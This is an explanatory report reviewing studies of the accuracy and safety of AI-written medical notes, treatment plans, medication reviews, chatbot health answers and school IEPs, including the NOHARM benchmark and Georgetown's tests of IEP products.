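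Fox and colleagues then had one of the models review a sample of 115 scribes' notes again, with a more lenient instruction to keep any error that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. The share of these same notes judged to contain an error rose from 27.8% under the strict procedure to 96.5%.

Two clinicians checked samples of the surviving findings and upheld 20 of 21 in one sample and 12 of 12 in another. They also judged all 13 rejected candidates they saw to be real errors, which suggests that the strict count is too low. But they accepted 45 of the 46 items, and people asked to confirm errors may tend to agree.

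The strict rule led the models to reject suspected omissions especially often. They upheld only 6.1% of them, compared with 32.2% of suspected errors in doses or measurements. A reviewer can check a dose against the transcript, but can nearly always argue that a missing detail was unimportant. The rule may be why omissions made up just 23.1% of Fox and colleagues' findings, compared with 83.8% of Draper and colleagues'. The audit found omissions in 15.4% of notes, close to Taylor and colleagues' 18%.

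The test conditions may also have added errors. The scribes had no access to a patient record, and they often made up a name, sex or date that a record would have supplied. One note named a patient "Gemzar", a chemotherapy drug. Without the invented identities and dates, the share of notes with an error falls from 31.3% to 24.8%.

Evidence from everyday use also shows errors but gives no comparable rate. Healthwatch England, the patients' watchdog, found that scribes were getting drugs and diagnoses wrong in NHS records (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*). In a randomized trial of two scribes, doctors had somewhat less burnout, but the software produced clinically significant inaccuracies (Xi, 2026, *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time*). The trial measured errors by surveying doctors, not by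 checking their notes.

### How doctors' own documents compare

The best comparison is of discharge summaries, which family doctors and nursing homes use to continue a patient's care after a hospital stay. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (*JAMA Internal Medicine*, 2025) covers 100 stays of three to six days at the University of California, San Francisco. GPT-4 Turbo wrote a summary of each stay from the clinical notes. Twenty-two physicians assessed these and the summaries doctors had originally written, without knowing who had written which. Two hospital doctors independently checked each pair for errors against the full notes.

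| Average errors per summary | Model | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 1.75 | 0.86 |
| Inaccuracies | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Hallucinations | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| All errors | 2.91 | 1.82 |

The model left out about twice as much as the physicians did and got more details wrong, but it did not invent more. The small difference in hallucinations could easily be chance. Some of the physicians' "hallucinations" may have been true, since a doctor who had treated the patient could know things that nobody had written down.

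Reviewers liked the model's and the physicians' summaries about equally. On a scale of potential harm from 0 to 7, the average error scored 1.35 in the model's summaries and 1.34 in the physicians'. Whole summaries averaged 0.84 for the model and 0.36 for the physicians, probably because the model's contained more errors. Both of these averages are below the level for mild distress or inconvenience. Six of the model's errors and five of the physicians' could have caused permanent harm, and all but one of these 11 were omissions.

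In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record-Based Large Language Model*, Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) found almost the reverse pattern in 100 admissions at NYU Langone Health in New York. Senior doctors rated the model's summaries as more complete than the physicians', but with more confabulations. They rated the summaries after junior doctors had spent three minutes editing each one, so some of the model's confabulations remained after a quick review. The junior doctors had changed 31.5% of the model's text and 44.8% of the physicians'.

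The two hospitals used different software and prompts, and asking for a short summary tends to produce more omissions. The NYU team also rated pairs of edited summaries, while the San Francisco team counted errors in unedited ones. We therefore can't safely assume that models always omit more than doctors, or always invent more.

UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) describes a Veterans Health Administration study in which 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five simulated visits. Thirty blinded raters preferred the human notes in every case. epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026) reports a gap as large as 23 points on a 50-point scale. Some of the recordings were difficult, with accented speech, background noise and masks, according to NEJM Clinician.

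The clinicians in this study had an advantage over most doctors because they could listen to a recording without caring for a patient at the same time. The rating scale is also unreliable. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier test in which two ratings of the same 220 emergency notes had a correlation of 0.07. Random disagreement between raters is unlikely to explain why the human notes scored higher in all five cases, but it makes the exact size of the gap uncertain.

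Ordinary clinical notes also contain errors. Omissions are particularly common in intensive care, according to *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds*. A supplier's own study, cited by Fox and colleagues, found hallucinations in 31% of its AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same visits. The supplier had an interest in a favourable result, but the comparison is still useful because a scribe's error rate means little without a human rate measured in the same way.

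A fuller note doesn't necessarily lead to more treatment, either. In *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use*, notes written by AI scribes included more psychiatric symptoms than other notes. But visits with an AI scribe had 17% lower odds of leading to a psychiatric referral, a new diagnosis or an antidepressant than visits without a scribe. Visits with a human scribe showed no clear difference in these odds. The researchers compared past visits rather than assigning scribes at random, so doctors who chose to use AI may have differed in how readily they treated psychiatric symptoms.

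## How often do AI treatment plans contain harmful errors?

A plan can be harmful even if the notes behind it are accurate, because the model may still choose the wrong tests or drugs. The most detailed evidence on those choices comes from NOHARM (Numerous Options Harm Assessment for Risk in Medicine), a benchmark that Wu and colleagues revised in 2026. AI advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37% for doing nothing.

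### How NOHARM works

A family doctor at Stanford Health Care can send a written question about a patient to a specialist, who replies after reading the patient's record. Wu and colleagues started with 4,356 of these consultations from 2023 and 2024. Physicians picked 149 that were detailed and clinically significant, and altered incidental details, such as exact ages and test results, so that nobody could identify the patients. Specialists then approved ten cases in each of ten specialties, after adding missing details or making minor changes to the recommendations in 61% of them.

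For each of the 100 cases, specialists also chose ten changes that should make no difference to the advice, such as an extra item in the patient's medical history. This produced another 1,000 versions.

To build a scoring list, the researchers asked eight models for good and bad recommendations on every case. Merging duplicates left 4,249 possible actions, about 42 per case. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, independently rated each action from 1 to 9.

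| Rating | Should the plan include the action? | Potential harm if the plan gets it wrong | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Yes | Severe | 24 |
| 8 | Yes | Moderate | 8 |
| 7 | Yes | Mild | 1 |
| 4 to 6 | Uncertain | None | 1/3 |
| 3 | No | Mild | 1 |
| 2 | No | Moderate | 8 |
| 1 | No | Severe | 24 |

An error counted as severe only if all three physicians graded it as severe. Otherwise the researchers lowered it to moderate.

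A model judge then matches each AI answer to the list. The judge agreed with three physicians (average weighted kappa of 0.80) about as well as the physicians agreed with one another (0.78). The main score is an F1 weighted by severity.

### One case from question to score

In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction after an infusion of nivolumab, a drug that helps the immune system attack cancer. Her skin turned blue, her blood pressure and pulse became unstable, and she had a rash and shivering fits. She has recovered and wants to continue treatment. Her next dose is due in two weeks, and her doctor asks whether she can have it.

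GPT-5.5's plan was to cancel the next dose, involve the patient's oncologist before any further treatment and refer her urgently to an allergy specialist. The judge found no errors in it. The plan from Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, was to go ahead with the infusion, but more slowly and with a steroid and antihistamines beforehand, and to warn her that another reaction could be worse.

The ratings below are invented, to show how such answers turn into scores.

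| Action | Rating | Weight | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the next dose | 9 | 24 | Included | Missing |
| Involve her oncologist first | 8 | 8 | Included | Missing |
| Refer urgently to an allergy specialist | 8 | 8 | Included | Missing |
| Warn her about another reaction | 8 | 8 | Included | Included |
| Baseline blood tests | 7 | 1 | Included | Missing |
| Give the next dose with preventive drugs | 1 | 24 | Not included | Included |

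GPT-5.5 gets all 49 points for needed actions and loses none, so its F1 is 1. Gemini gets 8 points for right actions and 24 for a wrong one. Its precision is 8/32, its recall is 8/49 and its F1 is about 0.20. Most of the loss comes from a single decision that counts twice here, because giving the dose also means failing to hold it. (NOHARM's specialists could mark options as excluding each other, so the real scoring may differ.)

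Like GPT-3.5's HIV plan, Gemini's plan is consistent with the patient's record. A reviewer would notice the mistake only if they knew that guidance advises stopping the drug after a reaction this severe.

### What the systems got wrong

Wu and colleagues focused on 20 recent language models and four clinical tools that retrieve information from medical articles or guidelines. The clinical tools made the fewest severe errors. AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026) lists these tools as its own and those of OpenEvidence, Doximity and Glass Health, and reports that AMBOSS's had the lowest severe error rate, at 2.9%. *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them* (Klaus and MacCarthy, 2026) reports that rates for the general models ranged from 8.9% for GPT-5.5 to about 24.5% for Llama 4 Maverick.

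More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. A plan that recommends nothing can fail only by omission, so its 37% severe error rate means that 37% of the cases must have had at least one action that all three physicians considered vital. If four-fifths of GPT-5.5's severe errors were omissions, it missed a vital action in about 7% of all cases, or nearly one in five of the cases that had one. By the same rough calculation, the worst model missed a vital action in more than half of those cases.

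Every model also did worse when irrelevant details changed, although performance dropped less for the clinical tools than for the general models. A family doctor who mentions an old, unrelated illness could therefore get a worse plan than one who leaves it out.

The extra versions make the sample look larger than it is. Answers to different versions of one case tended to be right or wrong together, with a correlation $\rho$ of 0.5 to 0.85. With 11 versions per case, the 1,100 tasks carry about as much information as

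$$\frac{1{,}100}{1+10\rho}$$

independent ones, or between 116 and 183. This is too few to rank the four clinical tools reliably. Wu and colleagues found no significant differences in severe errors among them, although AMBOSS advertises its first place.

### What a severe-harm rate means

Klaus and MacCarthy overstate the results when they interpret them to mean that GPT-5.5's health answers could cause severe harm almost one time in ten. The cases were questions that had puzzled a family doctor, and physicians selected them partly for their clinical significance. Most people who ask a chatbot about their health have simpler problems. Wu and colleagues themselves warn against treating the rates as a measure of how often harm happens in real care.

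The rates also depend on the assumption that a doctor would follow the plan exactly and do nothing else. The judge was strict, and often scored an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up. If a plan starts a new drug and doesn't mention a return visit, most doctors would probably arrange one anyway. They are less likely to notice a missing test for a disease they hadn't considered.

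Other features of the scoring could make the systems look safer than they are. An error counted as severe only if every physician rated it severe, so a single dissent excluded it. The precision score covers only recommendations that match something on the list, so inventing a drug that isn't listed might not lower a model's score.

Doctors may also get worse answers than the published scores suggest. Wu and colleagues ran the main tests through programming interfaces. When they tested clinical products by hand on the 100 basic cases, the scores were lower in every comparison they could make, although updates between the two sets of tests may explain some of the gap.

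They were also concerned that using text-only cases could understate how well a system does when it can see a rash or a scan. Their other concern was that most of the raters worked in academic hospitals, where doctors may expect more tests and referrals than a rural family doctor would. Neither concern seems likely to explain an eightfold difference between systems that answered the same questions.

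Wu and colleagues reasonably argue that critics should compare AI advice with what patients would otherwise get, since many wait a long time for a specialist. The doctor's own plan is a better comparison than doing nothing, because a doctor who writes to a specialist has already seen the patient and would normally do something while waiting. In the same paper's randomized trial, physicians without AI scored lower than those with it. This comparison may still favour the models, because a doctor can lose points for not writing down advice that she would give in person.

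Scoring plans only for medical harm also leaves out the cost of unnecessary care. Stanford Health Policy's *Comparative Cost of Care Recommended by LLMs vs. Treating Physicians* describes a 2026 study in which 24 AI systems wrote plans for 200 real outpatient and emergency visits. The AI plans cost an average of $314 per visit at Medicare rates, compared with $97 for the physicians' plans. In two-thirds of the visits, the physician ordered no tests, but every AI system recommended some. Telling the systems to consider cost only partly closed the gap.

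The physicians may not always have been right, and they had seen the patients, while the models had only notes. But a model that orders a standard set of tests for everyone will rarely miss a vital one, so it can score well on NOHARM and still waste a lot of money. Unnecessary tests can also lead to false alarms and further procedures.

### A medication review on real NHS records

While NOHARM uses reconstructed cases, *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025), by Normand, Borsi and colleagues, used the actual records of patients in north-west England. A medication review checks everything a patient takes and ends in a plan to start, stop or change drugs. The researchers had gpt-oss-120b, an open model OpenAI released in August 2025, carry out these reviews without retrieval. An experienced clinician then judged its reviews of 277 patients.

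| Step | Patients |
|---|---|
| Needed a change, and the model flagged a problem | 206 of 206 |
| Needed a change, and the model identified every problem correctly | 121 of 206 |
| Needed a change, and the model also proposed the right remedy | 71 of 206 |
| Needed no change, and the model proposed none | 59 of 71 |

The model's output was fully correct for 130 of the 277 patients (46.9%), including the 59 who needed no change. Of the patients who needed a change, only about a third got a fully correct plan.

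Some of the errors came from failing to account for how British doctors prescribe. One woman was meant to take 3.75 mg of ramipril a day, a dose that no single tablet provides, so her doctor had prescribed a 2.5 mg tablet and a 1.25 mg tablet. The model treated this as an accidental duplicate and recommended stopping the smaller one, even though the prompt included an explicit explanation that doctors often combine prescriptions to reach a dose.

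Other errors came from following guidelines without considering the patient. An 80-year-old woman with heart failure, kidney disease and frailty had come off four heart drugs nine months earlier. The model recommended restarting all four, which might have suited a younger patient. In other cases it chose the right goal but an unsafe way to reach it, such as stopping amitriptyline abruptly when the patient needed to reduce it gradually.

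The model also made plain factual errors. Monomil XL is a brand of isosorbide mononitrate, a heart drug, but the model implied in one case that it was an opioid, in another that it was a calcium channel blocker, and in a third that it contained clopidogrel, which prevents blood clots.

Normand and colleagues classed 25 of the 178 failures as factual and 153 as failures to apply knowledge in context, a ratio of about six to one. They conclude that retrieval and medical training would not fix most of the problems. But the 153 include 30 failures to understand how British healthcare works, which they attribute partly to a gap in the model's knowledge. Counting these 30 as factual would reduce the ratio to about two to one. Contextual failures would still be more common, but better reference material might help more than the original ratio suggests.

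A clinician also graded the harm that could result if someone followed the faulty advice without further review. Of the errors, 48.3% could have caused no harm, 43.5% mild harm and 7.5% moderate harm. One error could have caused severe harm, and none seemed likely to cause death. Moderate or severe harm was therefore possible for roughly 4% to 5% of the 277 patients. The researchers caution that changes to long-term drugs may be less dangerous than emergency decisions.

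The only potentially severe error was advice to stop verapamil immediately, although the patient needed it to control their heart rate. The prompt's example of a good recommendation, for a patient with a drug interaction, began "Stop verapamil immediately". The match may be a coincidence, but the prompt also included instructions to be decisive and avoid vague advice such as "consider reducing" a dose. Normand and colleagues accept that these instructions may have contributed to the model's overconfidence. The model also lacked information that a family doctor would normally have, because the records contained only coded entries and no free-text notes.

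The perfect score for spotting problems is less impressive than it looks. The clinician saw the model's answers while judging the cases and could have been influenced to agree with them. When the researchers reran the model on patients it had cleared, it cleared them again only 62.9% of the time. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap between a patient's best and worst scores over ten runs averaged 0.55, so the same record could produce a good plan on one run and a poor one on another.

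### Harmful advice that follows the guidelines

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports on AI advice in everyday use at 16 primary care clinics in Kenya between July and September 2024. Physicians reviewed 1,469 records. They found hallucinations in 50 (3.4%) and actively harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%), although the advice agreed with local guidelines in 1,455 (99%).

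The usual checks can miss many harmful recommendations. Only 14 records contained advice that departed from the guidelines, so a check for guideline violations would have missed at least 101 of the 115 records with harmful recommendations. A check for hallucinations would have missed at least 65, and a clinic that used both checks would still have missed at least 51.

Sixty-seven of the harmful recommendations got past the clinicians and appeared in the final notes. But the tool also helped remove a risk from the clinician's original notes in 118 cases. Neither figure measures how many patients were injured.

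None of this work tested nursing care plans. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) came closer by comparing five models with Kenyan clinicians on 507 scenarios from 12 areas of nursing. Physicians rated the answers for accuracy, safety and other qualities without knowing who had written them. But each answer addressed a single question about one point in time. A care plan has to guide staff on every shift for several weeks, so a model that answers such questions well could still write a plan that omits something a night nurse needs.

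### Are medical tools safer than general models?

Tools built for medicine do better on NOHARM, but general models beat them on other tests. The best-known comparison is *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* by Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), which *Nature Medicine* published in June 2026. It compared GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 with two clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* gives some of the scores. On medical licensing questions, Gemini got 97.4%, OpenEvidence 89.6% and UpToDate 88.4%. On HealthBench questions, GPT got 88.0%, while the clinical tools got 62.6% and 61.3%.

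OpenAI's HealthBench tests models on 5,000 realistic health conversations, and 262 physicians helped with the grading. Normand and colleagues cite early scores of 60% for OpenAI's o3 and 32% for GPT-4o. A score is a share of the available points, so 60% doesn't mean 40% of the answers were harmful. Vishwanath and colleagues' 88% isn't directly comparable with o3's 60%, because they used only some of the questions and a different panel of AI judges.

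A successor, HealthBench Professional (2026), uses real chats with clinicians. Wu and colleagues cite it as evidence that models have improved unevenly at complex treatment decisions, even though they now do extremely well on tests of medical knowledge. By November 2026, companies such as Medscape were advertising their results on both this test and NOHARM.

*Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes a public dispute over the *Nature Medicine* paper. Peer reviewers objected that the general models may have been trained on the benchmark answers. In response, the researchers added 100 questions from real physicians and had other physicians judge the answers without knowing their source. The general models again performed better. OpenEvidence accused the researchers of a conflict of interest, saying that they had asked for access to its software to build a competing product and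 that it had refused. The researchers stand by their results and their disclosures. A later preprint rated OpenEvidence higher, but the company had helped collect the data and paid the physicians who judged the answers.

The results probably differ partly because the tests measure different things. In Vishwanath and colleagues' study, physicians ranked answers for clarity and completeness as well as correctness and safety. The researcher Marzyeh Ghassemi told Spichak that this favours general models because they write more fluently. NOHARM scores only the actions in an answer, which is closer to what matters in a treatment plan. The two comparisons also have only one clinical tool in common, OpenEvidence.

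The prompt also affected results in NOHARM. Asking for a complete answer improved the general models' performance but made the clinical tools do worse, perhaps because their makers had already given them detailed instructions. The clinical tools differ from the general models in so many ways that their lead doesn't prove retrieval makes plans safer. Comparing one model with and without retrieval would be a better test.

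Results in cancer care also favour a general model. In *AI-enabled clinical decision support in breast cancer care*, doctors at several centres rated ChatGPT-5 Thinking above OpenEvidence and Prof. Valmed without knowing which system had written each answer. Prof. Valmed is a certified medical device in the European Union, so certification did not guarantee the best advice. The researchers concluded that none of the systems was good enough to use alone.

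Scores on medical knowledge tests are a poor guide to how safely a model behaves. UVA Research News' *Study Finds AI Still Falls Short on Safety* (2026) describes MedGuard, a set of 1,000 questions on topics such as privacy, misspelled records and users who supply false information. All 16 models in the study tended to do better on ordinary medical questions than on these. The gap could partly be because the MedGuard questions were harder, but five medical professionals who answered 200 of them outscored the four models chosen for comparison. Telling the models to behave safely helped only slightly and inconsistently.

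### Chatbots that patients use

Half of the answers in a widely reported *BMJ Open* audit were "problematic", but that figure is a poor estimate for today's chatbots. BMJ's *Substantial amount of medical information provided by popular chatbots inaccurate and incomplete* (2026) reports that researchers asked each of five chatbots 50 questions in February 2025. The questions covered cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance, subjects that attract a lot of misinformation. The researchers wrote them to push the chatbots towards bad advice, and they acknowledge that this may have inflated the error rate. The models are also almost two years old now.

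An answer was problematic if it could plausibly lead someone to ineffective treatment, or to harm, without professional guidance. Experts rated 30% of the answers somewhat problematic and 20% highly problematic. ScienceAlert gives totals of 58% for Grok, 52% for ChatGPT and 50% for Meta AI. (BMJ's summary presents Grok's 58% as the share that were highly problematic, which looks like a slip.)

Open-ended questions produced 40 of the roughly 50 highly problematic answers, far more than questions with a fixed answer. A request for a treatment plan is open-ended, so a chatbot that reliably answers "Does this vaccine cause autism?" may do worse when someone asks what to do about a child's fever.

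No chatbot in the audit gave a fully accurate list of references, and newer models still have this problem. In *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information*, ChatGPT-5.2 invented 18% to 50% of its references and DeepSeek-V3.2 invented 10% to 58%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions, which at least makes readers less likely to mistake an invented source for a real one.

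Newer chatbots seem to do better on ordinary questions. In *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, four of these chatbots each answered 11 questions about a wrist injury. Eight of the 44 answers contained something inaccurate or misleading, four from Copilot and four from Gemini 3.5 Flash. The reviewers found no such errors in the answers from ChatGPT 5.5 or Perplexity, and no potentially harmful advice from any of the four. With only 44 answers, the true rate of harmful advice could still be almost 7%.

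## How accurate are AI-written plans for pupils?

Researchers have not yet tested AI-written school plans as thoroughly as NOHARM tested treatment advice. Most studies have rated how well teachers write individual IEP goals with and without ChatGPT, and ChatGPT does well by that measure. Researchers know much less about whether a drafted plan describes the pupil correctly.

### Goals written with ChatGPT

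In *Enhancing IEP Goal Development for Preschoolers with Autism*, Rakap and Balikci (2024) randomly assigned 30 teachers of autistic preschoolers to write IEP goals with or without ChatGPT. Both groups received written advice on making goals specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound, and the ChatGPT group also got a handout on using the software. According to GovTech's *AI for IEPs*, the 15 teachers with ChatGPT wrote goals that scored between 9.1 and 10 out of 10, while the other 15 teachers' goals scored between 5.5 and 9.2. Rakap had earlier found a similar benefit in a trial with 22 novice teachers, who also wrote their goals faster with ChatGPT.

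Experienced teachers seem to gain less. Edutopia's *Staying Human While Using AI for IEPs* (2026) describes a 2025 study led by Danielle Waterfield of the University of Virginia, in which 56 special educators from 22 US states wrote goals from a pupil's profile and then used ChatGPT to draft goals from the same profile. Ratings on six qualities, including clarity and measurability, showed no statistically significant difference between the two sets, though a study of this size could miss a small one. Most of the teachers surveyed thought the AI goals were as good as a special educator's or better.

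ChatGPT may also have changed what the goals were about. In Rakap and Balikci's trial, teachers who used it wrote a larger share of goals on communication, social skills, movement and self-care, while the control group wrote more on behaviour and early academic skills. ChatGPT could have reminded teachers of needs they would otherwise have neglected, or steered them towards the needs of a typical autistic child, whether or not their own pupil had them. We can't tell which happened from scores for how well the goals were written.

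### What a goal score leaves out

Rakap scored goals with the Revised Goals and Objectives Rating Instrument (R-GORI), which has ten yes-or-no items in four groups and gives one point for each "yes". The imaginary third-grader who reads 42 words a minute might get this goal: "By June, she will read an unfamiliar third-grade story aloud at 60 words a minute in three of four weekly checks, at school or at home." A rater could reasonably give this goal all ten points.

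| Part of the R-GORI | What the rater looks for | Points for the reading goal |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | The skill matters in daily life, and someone else would have to do the task if she couldn't | 2 of 2 |
| Generality | She can use the skill in different places, with different people and materials | 3 of 3 |
| Instructional context | Teachers and parents can teach it in ordinary settings, and the wording is plain | 2 of 2 |
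| Measurability | Anyone can observe the skill, and the goal states the standard and the conditions | 3 of 3 |

None of the ten items covers how fast the girl reads now, so the goal scores 10 out of 10 whatever her actual speed. Suppose her file contained no reading test and the model made up the figure of 42 words a minute. If she really reads 24, she would have to become two and a half times as fast in a year to meet the goal. If she reads 58, she could meet it within weeks and then have no reading goal for the rest of the year.

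The instrument measures something useful, since a vague goal gives parents little to enforce. But goals score well on it when they use standard wording, which language models are particularly good at producing. High scores are therefore weak evidence that a goal suits the pupil. Someone has to compare the goal with her records to find that out.

### How much teachers corrected

Chen and Ou (2026), in *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion*, came closer to measuring accuracy. They had GPT-5.5 read 25 synthetic interviews between parents and teachers and draft the fields of an IEP, such as the parent's main concern and the goals for the year. Two special-education teachers reviewed the drafts, accepting 64.25% of the fields as written and changing the rest.

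The second figure isn't an error rate, because a field counted as changed if the teacher altered a single word for style, while a mistake that neither teacher noticed counted as accepted. The teachers spent an average of 2.8 minutes on each case, compared with an estimated 30 minutes to fill in a blank form. But 2.8 minutes is not long to check a plan against an interview, and the candidate interviews averaged about 1,800 Chinese characters.

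The two teachers' final versions agreed in all 25 cases on the main area of need, the number of concerns and whether there was a secondary goal. Both teachers had started from the same GPT-5.5 draft and may have agreed partly because neither changed those parts of it, so the agreement may overstate how reliable their judgements were.

The study's clearest measure of faithfulness is whether the plans quoted parents accurately. Each plan had a field for the parent's own words, and for ten of the interviews, Chen and Ou used software to check whether those words appeared in the interview.

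| Model | Quotes found word for word | Share |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38 of 40 | 95.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 34 of 36 | 94.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15 of 32 | 46.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13 of 32 | 40.6% |

Some of the mismatches were only in punctuation. Ignoring punctuation raises the share of matching quotes to 59.4% for both GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, so about four in ten of their "quotes" still used different words. The task was to draw concerns from the parent's own words, and the instructions did not explicitly require exact copying. Paraphrasing was a fair reading of the task, and many of the paraphrases may have kept the meaning. In a signed plan, though, a paraphrase would appear as something the parent had said. A mother who remarked that her son was "a bit slow to talk" could be recorded as reporting a language delay.

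Training can make models copy text more accurately. Chen and Ou used 582 example plans to train a much smaller model that runs offline on a single consumer graphics card. Its share of exact quotes rose from 25% to 81%, and to 87.5% with different output settings. Its plans were also more similar to the teachers' corrected versions than those of the four larger models. The similarity score compares wording and general meaning, so a plan with a wrong number could still score well. Chen and Ou leave the educational quality of the goals to later research.

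### The Georgetown tests of two commercial products

Students at Georgetown University's Foo Law Lab, also called the Tech Impact Lab, tested two products that schools can buy. MagicSchool serves five million teachers and passes each task to models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. CoPilot comes from a newer company, Playground IEP. In *From Chalkboards to Algorithms*, Smith, Obinna and colleagues (2025) generated 200 IEPs from 20 prompts, each about an invented pupil with a different disability. They changed the pupil's sex, race, school stage or religion and kept the rest the same. *Schools Using AI Large Language Models to Meet Special Needs of Students*, by Mian and Obinna, gives a shorter account with further examples.

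| Problem | Product | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The same target for nearly every pupil | MagicSchool | 87% to 90% of plans, depending on the type of disability, set an 80% target |
| Different plans from identical input | Both | No output ever repeated exactly, with several versions shown for one pupil |
| A plan written from no information | CoPilot | Ten blank prompts, all of which produced plans |
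| Needs that nobody had reported | MagicSchool | Examples |
| Different content for boys and girls | Both | Examples |

An 80% target requires the pupil to perform a skill correctly four times out of five. This might suit spelling, but a child who crosses the road safely only four times out of five is in danger. The target is also too low for a pupil who already gets 85% right. Smith and colleagues point out that teachers overuse the same figure in their own plans, so the models probably learned it from such plans.

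The test prompts often contained no information about the pupil's academic level, so the software had little basis for choosing a different number. The result shows how MagicSchool responds when the description has little detail. Repeating the test with a pupil's actual scores in the prompt would show whether the target changes.

The lack of information also explains some of the needs that MagicSchool added. For a boy and a girl with autism, it added problems with social communication, sensory problems and difficulty with transitions to the plans. All three are common in autistic children, and a teacher who knows the pupil could delete any that are wrong. But a new teacher, or one who has just taken over the case, might assume that these needs came from an assessment.

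When Smith and colleagues entered only a single space, CoPilot chose a grade and a topic itself, writing "Let's assume the grade level is 5th grade", and produced a goal with benchmarks. If a teacher copied only the goal into the official form, the form would not show that the grade was an assumption. In another test, a separate tool for behaviour plans from CoPilot's maker gave an unnamed 16-year-old the name Jordan.

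### When the same pupil gets different plans

In some cases, the support changed between runs as well as the wording. The Georgetown students repeatedly asked CoPilot for goals for a 10-year-old Jewish boy or girl with ADHD. Mian and Obinna quote one plan that offered a quiet space for prayer and time off for religious holidays without academic penalty. Another allowed time for prayer and holidays only if this did not affect academic responsibilities. A third had no section on religious needs but proposed that the pupil attend a monthly cultural and religious discussion group.

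The CoPilot plans hardly varied in layout. Each had one annual goal, three quarterly benchmarks and three activities for each benchmark, and 90% of the outputs fitted one of three templates. A teacher who saw only one plan would have no reason to suspect that the next attempt might offer the pupil something different.

*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) reports a test of the IEP assistant in Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI helper. Identical input returned an identical plan, provided the spacing was also unchanged. Most of the plans still contained something unsuitable for actual use, such as staff training, which does not belong in a child's plan. The test used deliberately weak descriptions of the pupil, but the unsuitable content appeared regardless of input quality. Khanmigo's consistency would make its mistakes easier to reproduce and report, but no less frequent.

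Instability also makes the best-known Georgetown finding harder to interpret. MagicSchool received identical descriptions of two autistic 13-year-olds, except that one was a boy and the other a girl. Neither description listed favourite subjects. The boy's plan mentioned strengths "particularly in subjects related to technology and science", while the girl's referred only to "specific subjects".

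This fits a familiar stereotype, but one pair of plans can't show that the pupil's sex caused the difference. Suppose MagicSchool mentioned technology in 30% of its plans for autistic pupils, whatever their sex. There would still be a 21% chance ($0.3 \times 0.7$) that a single pair would mention it only for the boy. To rule out chance, the testers would have to run each version many times and compare the totals.

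In the published design, 20 prompts produced 200 plans, an average of ten per prompt. That is too few to cover the 72 possible versions of each prompt, which combine two sexes, three racial groups, three school stages and four religious labels. Smith and colleagues write that only "some" of the plans differed between boys and girls.

CoPilot's difference was more systematic but appeared only in social science. For a girl, the goals focused on women's contributions to history and less on her disability. For a non-binary pupil, they shifted in the same way towards non-binary and LGBTQ+ people. Boys and pupils of unspecified sex got ordinary goals. Smith and colleagues found no trend by race or religion in CoPilot's outputs.

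### How far the Georgetown results reach

The testers used the versions that the two companies offer to anyone who visits their websites or signs up. A district's paid version might have different settings or access to pupils' records. The work dates from spring 2025, and both companies could have changed their models several times since. The researchers were students supervised by three members of staff, and they mainly wanted to know whether the products would comply with a Colorado law on AI. Two reviewers coded the plans independently and agreed a respectable 87% of the time, but most findings appear as examples without a count.

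The pupils were also invented, and nobody wrote IEPs for them by hand. So the tests can't show how often either product gets a fact about a real child wrong, or whether a teacher would have done better.

MagicSchool matched its accommodations to the disability fairly well, such as reading support for dyslexia and mobility aids for physical disabilities. It also stayed on task when the testers asked it to bake a pie, while CoPilot did not. Its plans for complex neurological conditions used balanced language, but those for anxiety and Tourette syndrome sometimes focused more on problems than strengths, by a ratio of 9 to 5 on the students' scale.

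CoPilot's design makes good plans harder to get. Teachers can't paste a full assessment into its input box, which has a strict character limit, or correct one section of the output by hand within the tool. Casey Celeste, a teacher interviewed by Edutopia, instead gives ChatGPT everything she knows about a pupil except the name. Her notes cover reading level, recent test results, interests and frustrations, and she asks ChatGPT to organize them into goals. The Georgetown tests are weak evidence about plans written this way.

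### Plans that people wrote

Teachers wrote careless IEPs long before chatbots existed. Stacy Hawthorne, a former teacher who was then chair-elect of the nonprofit Consortium for School Networking, told GovTech that her son's IEP once contained another boy's name several times because his teacher, who had more than 35 plans to write, had copied from one to the next. Such a mistake can disclose private information and give a child someone else's goals.

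Some teachers were already writing repetitive IEPs before consumer AI. Olivia Coleman, who worked with Waterfield on the ChatGPT study, is reviewing 1,100 anonymized IEPs from that period. Blad (2025) reports in *Teachers Are Using AI to Help Write IEPs. Advocates Have Concerns* that Coleman can often tell when the same teacher wrote a group of them, because the language and objectives repeat. The software that many schools already used offers menus of ready-made goals that a teacher can add with a click.

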